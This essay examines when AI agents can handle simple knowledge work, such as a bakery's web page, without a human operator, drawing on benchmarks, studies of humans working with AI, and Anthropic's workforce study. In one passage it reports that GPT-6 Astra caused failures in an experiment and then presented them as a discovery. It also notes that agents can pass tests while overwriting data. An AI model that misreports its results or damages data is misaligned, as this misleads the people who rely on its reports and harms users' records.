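The biggest difference is in the size and kind of work. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and many are in specialist fields such as architecture and 3D design. A low score on them is weak evidence about whether AI can write a caption or build a one-page site. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI was already close to human experts at writing, web searches and administrative tasks on OpenAI's GDPval. Among recent models, Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the index, yet Mowshowitz found it not appreciably better for most everyday purposes. If that is right, the index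 now mostly measures differences between models on work harder than the bakery's.

Agents did no better on shorter jobs in the index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Agents couldn't do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game by playing it, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

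This seems to contradict METR's results, in which longer tasks are harder, and the idea that errors compound over a long job. The Center for AI Safety accepts that length is a good guide to difficulty within a field such as coding. Across different fields, the kind of work matters more than its length. For example, a long programming job can be easier for an agent than producing a short piece of music.

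Of the four marks of low-effort work, shortness is weak evidence that an agent can do a job alone, and familiarity is better evidence. The bakery's page is both short and familiar, and it is mostly text and code, which agents handle well. A fifteen-second jingle for the bakery would be just as short, but the owner couldn't tell from its length alone whether an agent could write it.

### A harder exam from Berkeley

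*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 professionals contributed to its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which are based on projects they had already finished. To avoid relying on human judges, the researchers wrote programs that compare most of an agent's results with the professional's own. An agent can earn partial marks, but it passes a task only with full marks.

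The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks, and Fable 5, running in Claude Code, passed 22.0%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports 26.2% for Codex, from an earlier version of the paper. Codex's pass rate fell steeply with difficulty, from 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group to none in the hardest.

Yiyou Sun told a reporter that the team built the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The agents it tested clearly had not surpassed people. But newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and the top score on the Remote Labor Index is now more than double Fable 5's, so the figure of one task in four is probably out of date.

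The reasons agents fail may still apply after the score is out of date. Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of an older model, Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents lacked specialist knowledge, so they improvised with short scripts instead of using the software a professional would use. This kind of failure should be much rarer with a bakery's page, which needs very little specialist knowledge.

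The exam also deliberately excludes small jobs. Its rules reject applying a colour filter to a video as too narrow and suggest moving a running cheetah from one video into another instead. Like the Remote Labor Index, it was not meant to cover low-effort work, so a headline that agents fail three out of four real tasks is easy to misread as a finding about simple jobs.

### Why usefulness rises slowly and handover comes suddenly

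Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are closer to ordinary office work. When one of its researchers, Anson Ho, earlier tried to hand over his job to AI, it failed every task. In October 2026 the group reported on a wider set of tasks, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the models against the requirements it sets for employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues report that a manager would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

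A model that meets 65% of a job's requirements may still be far from able to do the job, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. The report's main finding was therefore wrong, even though most of the report might have been fine.

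Hong and colleagues use these results to explain why AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes until the output meets the standard, and then people hand the task over to AI. Epoch's basic chart is the only task that has met the standard, and the group dropped it from the test and now partly automates it.

An invented example shows how steady improvement in an agent can lead people to hand over a whole job suddenly. A report has to meet 20 requirements, and a person takes an hour to write it by hand. Checking an agent's version takes ten minutes, plus three minutes to fix each missed requirement. The person's time costs $1 a minute. If a report goes out with any flaw, the client loses $50. Suppose the agent's misses are independent, so that the chance of a flawless report is the average share of requirements the agent meets,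 raised to the power of 20.

| Requirements met | Flawless reports | Cost of a person checking and fixing | Average loss if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | under 0.1% | $31 | $50 |
| 80% | 1% | $22 | $49 |
| 90% | 12% | $16 | $44 |
| 95% | 36% | $13 | $32 |
| 99% | 82% | $11 | $9 |

At 65% the agent is already useful, because it cuts the cost of a report from $60 to $31. The cost then falls gradually, and through most of the table the client would lose money by dropping the person. From 95% to 99% the agent saves the person only about two more minutes, but the loss from sending reports out unchecked falls from $32 to $9. That is less than the cost of the check, so the client can stop checking, and the person's work on each report goes from eleven minutes to none.

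Measuring only the time saved would show little change just before the handover, and counting only flawless reports would show little before 90%. The Berkeley exam has a similar gap between partial and complete success. On its easiest group of tasks, Codex earned 64.7% of the available marks but passed only 38.1% of the tasks. The gap also appears in the 2025 results of the Remote Labor Index. When evaluators compared two agents' failed attempts, they generally preferred those of newer models, even though these models rarely passed.

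The switch is less sharp in practice. Flaws tend to cluster in a few bad outputs, and some flaws cost much more than others. If a flawed report cost $500 instead of $50, the average loss at 99% would be $91, and the client would keep the person. The client also has to know that the agent has reached 99%, and the phrase "partly automates" suggests that even Epoch still has people do some of the work on its charts.

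Different thresholds also mean that sudden handovers needn't add up to a sudden change in the economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts abrupt surges in AI's ability on a few tasks with steady improvement across many. In the example of the invented client, the handover is abrupt even though the agent improves steadily. If thousands of tasks cross their thresholds at different times, the total number handed over could rise quite smoothly while each operator sees a particular task disappear at once.

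Removing the chart task keeps Epoch's average low, because a test that drops each task once a model can do it will always consist of tasks that models can't do. The six models that Hong tested in November also fell short, but a reader who looked only at results like these would never see AI take over a task from a person. Tests of difficult work tend to have this problem, since researchers have little reason to keep including tasks that every model gets right.

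### Small software projects

The bakery's page is a small software project, and agents could already do some of those alone in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 2.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but one of its successes was an interactive chart on a web page. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that agents could easily make simple web visualizations that only required writing code, though these were a small part of remote work. They are a larger part of the simple knowledge work considered here.

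The same researchers named web development as a field where agents failed because they couldn't check their work. A page can run without errors and still have a button hidden behind a photograph, which an agent that only reads code may miss. Agents have since got much better at using a screen. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating computer programs. An agent with that ability can open the bakery's page, fill in the order form and see what happens, as the freelancer did.

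Terminal-Bench comes closest to testing small, well-specified technical jobs. It has about a hundred tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and a program checks the results. According to Sun and colleagues, the tasks take minutes to hours. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 82% of them. The same agent and model passed 23.3% of the part of the Berkeley exam that can also be done without a graphical screen. The gap between the scores is a good measure of how much an agent's success depends on the size of the job and the specialist knowledge it needs.

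If AI also succeeded on 82% of pages like the bakery's, the owner should still keep the freelancer's check. At $200 per failure, an 18% failure rate would cost an average of $36 a page, and a $15 check that caught three-quarters of the failures would avoid $27 of that. But the success rate on such pages may be higher, because Terminal-Bench's tasks are meant to be more challenging than a one-page bakery site, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model.

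Writers at the newsletter Latent Space had early access to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and used more than 20 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) trying it on every practical task they could think of. They concluded that it belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". That is strong praise from people who build software, but they chose the tasks themselves and didn't give a success rate that a client could use.

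An agent can also pass a test despite doing damage along the way. It might build a working order form but overwrite the bakery's list of existing orders while testing it. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews seven sets of professional tasks, and only one, AutomationBench, includes a safety component. In the others, an agent could presumably get full marks for the form even if it had overwritten the orders.

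At the earlier prices, even a flawless operator isn't worth paying for once more than 92.5% of the agent's pages for the bakery are fit to publish. None of these tests measures that rate, but a model that OpenAI has since replaced scored 82% on harder technical tasks. Agents are therefore probably near the threshold for a page whose owner has already decided everything, and some may have passed it.

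## Whether the person directing the tool still improves the result

The calculations so far leave out the possibility that a freelancer who checks an agent's page makes it worse, for example by breaking a form that already worked. To find out what a person adds, researchers need to compare an AI that the person directs with the same AI working alone. Neither the studies of speed nor the Remote Labor Index makes this comparison.

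Suppose p is the share of pages the AI gets right, r the share of its bad pages that the freelancer repairs, and s the share of its good pages that the freelancer spoils. Then

change in the share of good pages = (1 − p) × r − p × s.

If the freelancer repairs half of the bad pages and spoils one good page in twenty, the results are:

| Good pages from the AI alone | Good pages with the freelancer |
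|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.75% |

The freelancer's skill stays the same, but a better AI leaves fewer bad pages to repair and more good ones to spoil. When 95% of the AI's pages are good, the freelancer improves the overall result only if the share of bad pages they repair is more than 19 times the share of good pages they spoil.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a test for programming that is more direct than most of the existing evidence. It would compare four ways of working on real problems from open-source projects: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns.

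### What people still decide in Claude Code

The decisions operators make are one measure of what they contribute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts, listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

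People already left about 30% of the planning to Claude. The figures don't show whether Claude would have done the other 70% any worse than people did.

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Job titles didn't count, so an accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, is an expert at that task.

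A session was a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The results differed most between novices and everyone else:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
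| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be enough for most purposes. Occupation made little difference. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven points of the software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, though Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for.

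This suggests that knowing how to code now matters much less than knowing the problem. That helps a bakery owner who wants to direct the tool, since the owner knows what the page is for.

However, the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests are then evidence of success. A session that goes badly may also make its user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, but this doesn't remove either problem. Its researchers also couldn't see whether anybody used the code afterwards.

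The study also leaves out sessions in which Claude ran without a person steering it, although these are a substantial share of its use. If people already leave their simplest jobs to run unattended, the remaining sessions are those where they had a reason to stay involved, and the 70% overstates how much people decide across all use of the tool. Without unattended sessions for comparison, we also can't tell whether a novice steering Claude gets better or worse results than Claude running on its own.

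### When the AI does better alone

Experiments can answer that question if they test the person, the AI and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 such experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary).

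People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. But according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

Nielsen gives an example of each from that research:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
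| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who knew birds well also had a good idea of when to trust the AI. People judging hotel reviews did only slightly better than chance, and they didn't know which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Most of these experiments used older systems that sort things into categories, so they are weak evidence about today's tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor covering only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. They had AI agents search for papers and extract the results, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

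In some of those experiments the person alone did better than the AI alone, so the result is less bad for operators than it sounds. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it is the higher of two noisy scores. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and without the outliers the shortfall drops to 0.20. Since Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models are probably out of date. Newer models would score higher on their own, which by the earlier arithmetic makes it harder for a person to help.

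A person and an AI together most often do worse than the AI alone on decisions with a right answer, where the AI is already better than the person. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares clinicians with and without AI in six medical settings, using 8,723 judgments of single cases. In every setting, clinicians did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. The shortfall was sometimes small. For melanoma, it was a quarter of what the clinicians gained from using AI, and could be due to chance.

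Forecasting gives a similar result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human forecaster's predictions about new ventures with the best model's gave no improvement over the model alone. But the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the forecaster could not question the model or get it to revise its predictions.

Combining a person with AI has generally worked better in creative work than in other work, but it doesn't always help. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ones made by human experts, but there was no significant gain when AI modified the experts' advertisements. This shows that starting from a person's draft can limit what the AI achieves, but not what a person would add by directing the AI, as the bakery's freelancer does.

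### When a person still helps

In many of these experiments, the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Someone directing a tool can also ask questions, supply missing facts and request another version, and people do better when they can do these things.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71%. People working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

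The same researchers then looked at an experiment in which people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people working without it. The tasks were different, so being able to reply may not explain the whole contrast, but asking the AI to explain or reconsider plausibly helps.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at answering the questions alone was partly separate from skill at working with AI. People got more from the AI if they were better at working out what information it had, but they were no better at solving problems alone. A client who hires a freelancer to direct an AI tool may therefore be paying for a different skill from the one the freelancer's portfolio shows.

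An experiment on vibe coding is a closer match for the freelancer's job. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked people to recreate a picture of an animal by instructing GPT-5, which wrote code that drew it. In another condition, a second copy of GPT-5 gave the instructions. Each drawing went through fifteen rounds, and other people rated how closely it matched the original.

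After the first round, the two groups' drawings were about equally good. Those directed by people then improved by up to 23%, while those directed by AI got worse. People gave short instructions about what to change, averaging 18 words. GPT-5 wrote 755 words on average, mostly describing the animal in detail. Limiting it to 30 words didn't help, so length wasn't the main problem.

Choosing between versions mattered less. In each round, someone had to decide whether the new drawing was better than the previous one, and Hu and colleagues could give this job to AI with little or no loss as long as a person still wrote the instructions. Human oversight is usually pictured the other way around, with the AI doing the work and a person approving it.

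The people in this experiment had no private knowledge, since GPT-5 could also see the original picture. They were better at noticing what was wrong and saying how to fix it. That advantage may not last, because the gap narrowed when Claude Opus 4.5 gave the instructions instead of GPT-5, though the drawings it directed didn't improve from round to round either. Drawing a panda is also much simpler than building a website.

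The first round may matter most for low-effort work. If the first version of the bakery's page is good enough, the other fourteen are unnecessary. A person becomes useful when the first version isn't good enough, as when Mollick rejected the joyless literature course.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, measured how often this kind of correction rescues a simple job. They gave AI agents 322 real jobs from Upwork, which they had selected for being simple and well defined. An expert freelancer graded each result against a list of requirements. If it failed, the agent got the freelancer's comments and tried again:

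| Model | Acceptable on the first attempt | Acceptable after one round of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 34% |

Only about one in five failed jobs succeeded after the freelancers commented. Even that may overstate what the freelancers added, because the table compares one attempt without their help to two attempts with it. Some of the jobs might have succeeded on a second try without any comments. Yi and colleagues work for Upwork, which has an interest in showing that freelancers are still useful.

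With a person's comments, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 68% to 84% on web and software jobs. If a successful page is worth $200 to the bakery, those 16 points are worth $32, so the freelancer's comments would be worth buying at $15. On writing jobs, the success rate rose from 51% to 61%. If a caption is worth $4, those ten points are worth 40 cents, which pays for 24 seconds of the owner's time at $60 an hour. Yi and colleagues similarly conclude that AI alone is the best choice for low-value jobs. Newer models fail less often on simple jobs, so comments should now have fewer failures to fix.

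The clearest gains from combining people and AI are on harder tasks. In a data science competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), the best approaches, in which people chose the strategy and AI carried it out, beat either people or AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* cites a coding benchmark on which people alone passed 19% of the tasks and people with an agent passed 31%. The agent alone passed fewer than 1%, so the result is weak evidence about a page that agents can already build.

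### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People also direct the same tool in very different ways. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe an experiment with 244 consultants who could use GPT-4 however they liked. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, gives the details of the task. The consultants, all from Boston Consulting Group, read interview notes and business data about a fictional company. They then wrote its chief executive a memo recommending which of three brands to invest in. The researchers sorted them into three groups by how they used the AI:

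| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants (rounded) | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| How they worked | Went back and forth with the AI at every stage | Did the analysis themselves and asked for specific help | Handed over the whole task and changed little or nothing |
| Accuracy of the recommendation | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | High | High | Lower |
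| Effect on skills | Learned to work with AI and kept their business knowledge | Deepened their business knowledge but learned little about AI | Gained neither |

"Centaur" has a narrower meaning here than in "centaur phase". One centaur asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. A cyborg would more likely have asked the AI for the growth rate and then argued with it about the answer.

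Arguing with the AI didn't always keep the cyborgs from making mistakes. Some asked it to check its work, and its confident justification persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. A person can therefore put a lot of effort into directing a tool without making the result more accurate.

The self-automators come closest to showing what GPT-4 would have done alone. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of them accepted GPT-4's output unchanged. The self-automators' lower scores suggest that the centaurs' involvement improved the work. But the consultants chose how to work, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might produce a much better memo from one prompt.

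The finding about skills gives a firm a reason to keep people involved even when they don't improve today's memo, because it may need experienced staff later. But the self-automators missed a chance to learn, which is different from losing skills they already had, and a single task is too short to show skills fading. The bakery owner also has little reason to become good at building web pages.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that she would warn against automating a recommendation like this one, but that automation seems fine for repetitive, menial, low-risk work. The bakery's weekly posts mostly fit that description.

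### Knowledge or approval

On a low-effort task, the person directing the tool can supply information it lacks or simply approve the result. For example, a bakery owner improves a post by telling the agent that the shop will close on Friday. If the owner reads five captions and publishes them unchanged, the owner accepts responsibility for the captions without improving them.

An operator who has knowledge the tool lacks also has to pass it on. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to three AI models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used a web search or any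 other method they chose.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. Other users got a correct suggestion but didn't include it in their answer. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what is missing.

Doctors had written a complete description for the AI that worked "alone", so this result isn't simply another case of people making an AI worse. Most tests of AI working alone, including the Remote Labor Index, start from a good brief, so they don't measure how much the brief contributes. For the bakery's page, the brief may be most of what the freelancer contributes.

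A tool can get a good brief without anyone directing it through the task. For example, the owner can put the holiday closings in a calendar that the tool reads. Once the tool has those facts, the experiments give little reason to expect that someone who only approves its work will improve the result, especially if that person can't tell good work from bad.

Taste is harder to write down in advance. The owner may not know what is wrong with a caption until they read it, and Hu and colleagues' drawings suggest that people are good at this kind of correction. But each correction gives the agent an example to follow, so the owner may have less to correct the next Monday.

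## Whether people can keep up with checking, and when checking can be dropped

The bakery's owner can read five short captions in under a minute, but someone who directs many agents at once has far more to check. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck, limiting how much the agents can get done.

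### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees.

By August 2026, agents that Anthropic employees had started were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in the research department. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers assumed everyone works 40 hours a week and added up the hours of all the agents in a session, so ten agents running side by side for an hour count as ten hours. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how many agents people run than of how much useful work the agents do. It also leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them. With those included, agents' hours had already passed employees' hours in March,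 according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

Engineers were also adding changes to the company's code about five times as often as in December 2025. The company was growing fast anyway, so the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Adopters' output rose sharply after they started using agents, but they chose when to start, and some may have picked a month when they had a lot of code to write.

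The researchers also compared each person's agent-written code with their handwritten code from the same month and the same part of the company's codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two about equally often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that checking is unnecessary, because the comparison leaves out agent-written code that engineers rejected before adding it, as well as faults that nobody has noticed yet.

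The agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. To estimate how much there was to read, the researchers converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week of agents' output | Share of a 40-hour week |
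|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

For non-technical staff as a whole, the reading would take about half the work week. Engineers couldn't finish it, because it would take them more than the 168 hours in a week.

Nobody needs to read all of it. The bakery's freelancer can test the order form without reading its code, but finding a mistake in a contract takes longer than reading the contract. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much checking the work needs, though it shows that engineers have to choose what to look at.

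Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. They write standing instructions, build dashboards to monitor their agents, and have one agent review another's output. One employee's agent sorts the requests that come from other agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the next spring, based on an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The 22% is a share of sessions, which vary in length, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes it as a share of employees' time.

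The company has also changed whom it hires. Junior people fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. The number of juniors hired may not have fallen, because the company tripled in size in a year. If technical hiring had also tripled, that number would have stayed the same. But some managers said AI had led them to cut back on hiring: roughly one in three of those in machine learning and one in five of those in software, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

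Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently. Both are useful for directing agents, and people usually develop them in junior jobs. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually have no senior engineers.

### Why Anthropic is an unusual case

Anthropic's staff build the model they use, so they can change it or the tools around it when something doesn't suit them. They are also under pressure to use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes an employee who felt "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Staff presumably worry less than paying customers about the cost of running another agent, so they may run more agents and have more output to read.

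*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that over half of them also think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030, compared with 5% of US adults. People who expect this much of AI may delegate work that others would do themselves.

Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study because Anthropic was expecting to sell shares to the public soon. Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The company also sells agents, and announcing that its staff can't keep up with them advertises how much they produce.

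There is some evidence of the same problem at companies that use Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 of them. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes what people at these companies called "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions sent to the IT team. The sender spends a few seconds on a message that takes a colleague much longer to decipher. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast used outdated assumptions. In cases like these, someone still does the checking, but it isn't the person who saved the time.

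### New work, or a reason to remove the person

Hochstein, who blogs about software and its failures, interprets the study using cognitive systems engineering. This field grew out of safety research in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over the control of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. Meta-work is a good example, since a few years ago hardly anyone had to review an agent's performance or sort its requests.

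Some of this new work exists because the agents are bad at working with people. One engineer complained that, like small children, they ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein says this happens because agents don't have a good picture of what the engineer is doing, so they can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile. Better agents might eliminate this part of the new work.

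The same figures can also be an argument for removing the person. If the agent spends 80% of a five-hour session waiting for someone, making it infinitely fast would only cut the session to four hours, while removing the waits would cut it to one. A firm that wants to save time therefore has much more to gain from removing the person than from buying a faster agent, provided the result is still good enough.

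Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle employee. If the extra output isn't worth having, the time agents spend waiting for a person is not a reason to remove that person.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes the need for people as either a bottleneck that limits the gains from AI or a "force multiplier" that keeps people employed. Peter McCrory, who worked on the workforce study, told Axios that human direction is more valuable on the most complex tasks because Claude does worst on them. By the same reasoning, human direction is least valuable on simple tasks.

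One team at Anthropic wrote short pieces of text for the company's products, including the greetings on Claude's website, which is work much like writing the bakery's captions. In spring 2026 the team built a system that let agents write the text, and then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Writing greetings apparently no longer took most of the team's attention, but its members kept their jobs. So Hochstein can be right about the people even if they are no longer needed for the task.

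New work of this kind saves time only if the task comes back often enough. Suppose the bakery's owner spends ten minutes a week directing the posts, and it takes three hours to set up a standing instruction that replaces this. The owner gets the three hours back after 18 weeks. The same effort would never be worthwhile for a web page that the bakery replaces every five years.

### How much people already hand over

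In August 2025 Anthropic found that most of its employees could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Its engineers tended to delegate tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, covers far more people. Anthropic last updated it in June 2026. The index counts a conversation as automated if the user just gives an order, such as to translate a document, or keeps sending the work back for changes, such as to make an email more casual. This is a much looser definition than work without an operator, because somebody who asks for a more casual email is still directing the tool.

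In the latest edition, people left more decisions to Claude when they used an agent. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The edition gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, so it can't show whether the automated share has grown.

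In the clearest example, blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median in Claude Code was a single prompt from a person. Claude Code users more often have the strongest models, but Anthropic still found a gap in autonomy when it compared sessions that used the same model. Long agent tasks have become a bigger part of Claude's use over the past year, so people are probably delegating more overall. Users may still check the blog posts by reading and editing them in another program.

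People stay more involved in better-paid kinds of work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more in each turn. People seem to give more attention to work that is worth more, as we would expect from the earlier condition for keeping a person.

Shares from chat, coding tools and programmatic access (where a company's own software sends requests to the model) measure different things. A chat records most of the user's corrections. In a coding tool, the agent can run a test and correct itself, so the user has less to correct. A programmatic request may contain no sign of a person even if an employee approves every result later. The units also differ. A shop whose software requests 10,000 product descriptions may create 10,000 records, while somebody who writes one description over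 an afternoon of chatting creates one.

Combining the three can therefore make it look as if people are delegating more when they aren't. Suppose 45% of chats and 75% of programmatic requests are automated. If programmatic requests grow from a fifth of the sample to half, the combined share rises from 51% to 60%, even though neither rate has changed.

People also have more to check when they delegate more decisions. They leave the most to Claude's judgment on outputs such as websites and the least on outputs such as translations. A one-sentence request for a website therefore leaves the owner with more of the agent's decisions to check.

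### Four ways to check less

A client who can't check everything can check a random sample. If n results in the sample contain no failures, then with about 95% confidence

true failure rate < 3 ÷ n.

A $15 check on the bakery's page stops being worthwhile once fewer than 7.5% of pages fail, so 40 good pages in a row would be enough to justify dropping it. The payment system has a threshold of 0.03%, so it would need 10,000 good results in a row. A bakery wouldn't order 40 websites, so it couldn't run this test itself, but a company that sells a website-building tool could run it for all its customers. Sampling suits large batches of similar work, such as product descriptions or orders copied into a spreadsheet.

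Checking only a sample works badly for rare, serious errors. If one post in 200 wrongly describes a cake as free of nuts, a bakery owner who reads one post in ten will probably miss it. The owner would do better to read every post that mentions ingredients. A sample's results also go out of date when the model or the task changes.

Once somebody has written automated tests, they can check every result with almost no further effort. They suit anything with a definite right answer, such as whether a web page's links work or its Sunday hours match the calendar. They miss whatever nobody thought to test, and a page can pass them all and still look dreadful. If the calendar is wrong, the wrong hours will still pass.

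A second model can review things that are hard to turn into a test, such as a clumsy sentence or a photograph that doesn't match its caption. Reviewers of this kind can be far too lenient, as the inflated scores from the Remote Labor Index's AI judge showed. They can also share the first model's blind spots. In this invented example, an agent gets 10% of pages wrong, and each reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors it is able to see:

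| AI reviewers | Bad pages left if reviewers can see every error | Bad pages left if half the errors are invisible to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Two | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.2% | 5.1% |

When reviewers share blind spots, adding more soon stops helping. But the first reviewer still brings the failure rate below the bakery's 7.5% threshold, so the $15 check is no longer worth paying for. A mediocre reviewer can thus be enough to make a good operator unnecessary. Most of the remaining errors might involve facts that only the owner knows, such as a changed closing time. Five minutes of the owner's time costs $5 and could prevent up to $10 of losses per page, so a short check for wrong facts would still be worthwhile.

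Finally, the client can skip the check and fix mistakes when they turn up. This suits drafts, internal notes and page layout, where an error does little harm before somebody corrects it. But some mistakes are hard to reverse even when the work is quick to redo. Once the bakery has emailed 2,000 customers, an agent can rewrite the email in seconds, but the bakery can't unsend the first version.

Somebody also has to notice the mistake. If the order form silently loses one $40 order a day and nobody notices for thirty days, the bakery loses $1,200, even if the repair takes only a minute. An automatic test order every morning would limit the loss to about one day's missing orders, and the owner would only have to look at the form when the test failed.

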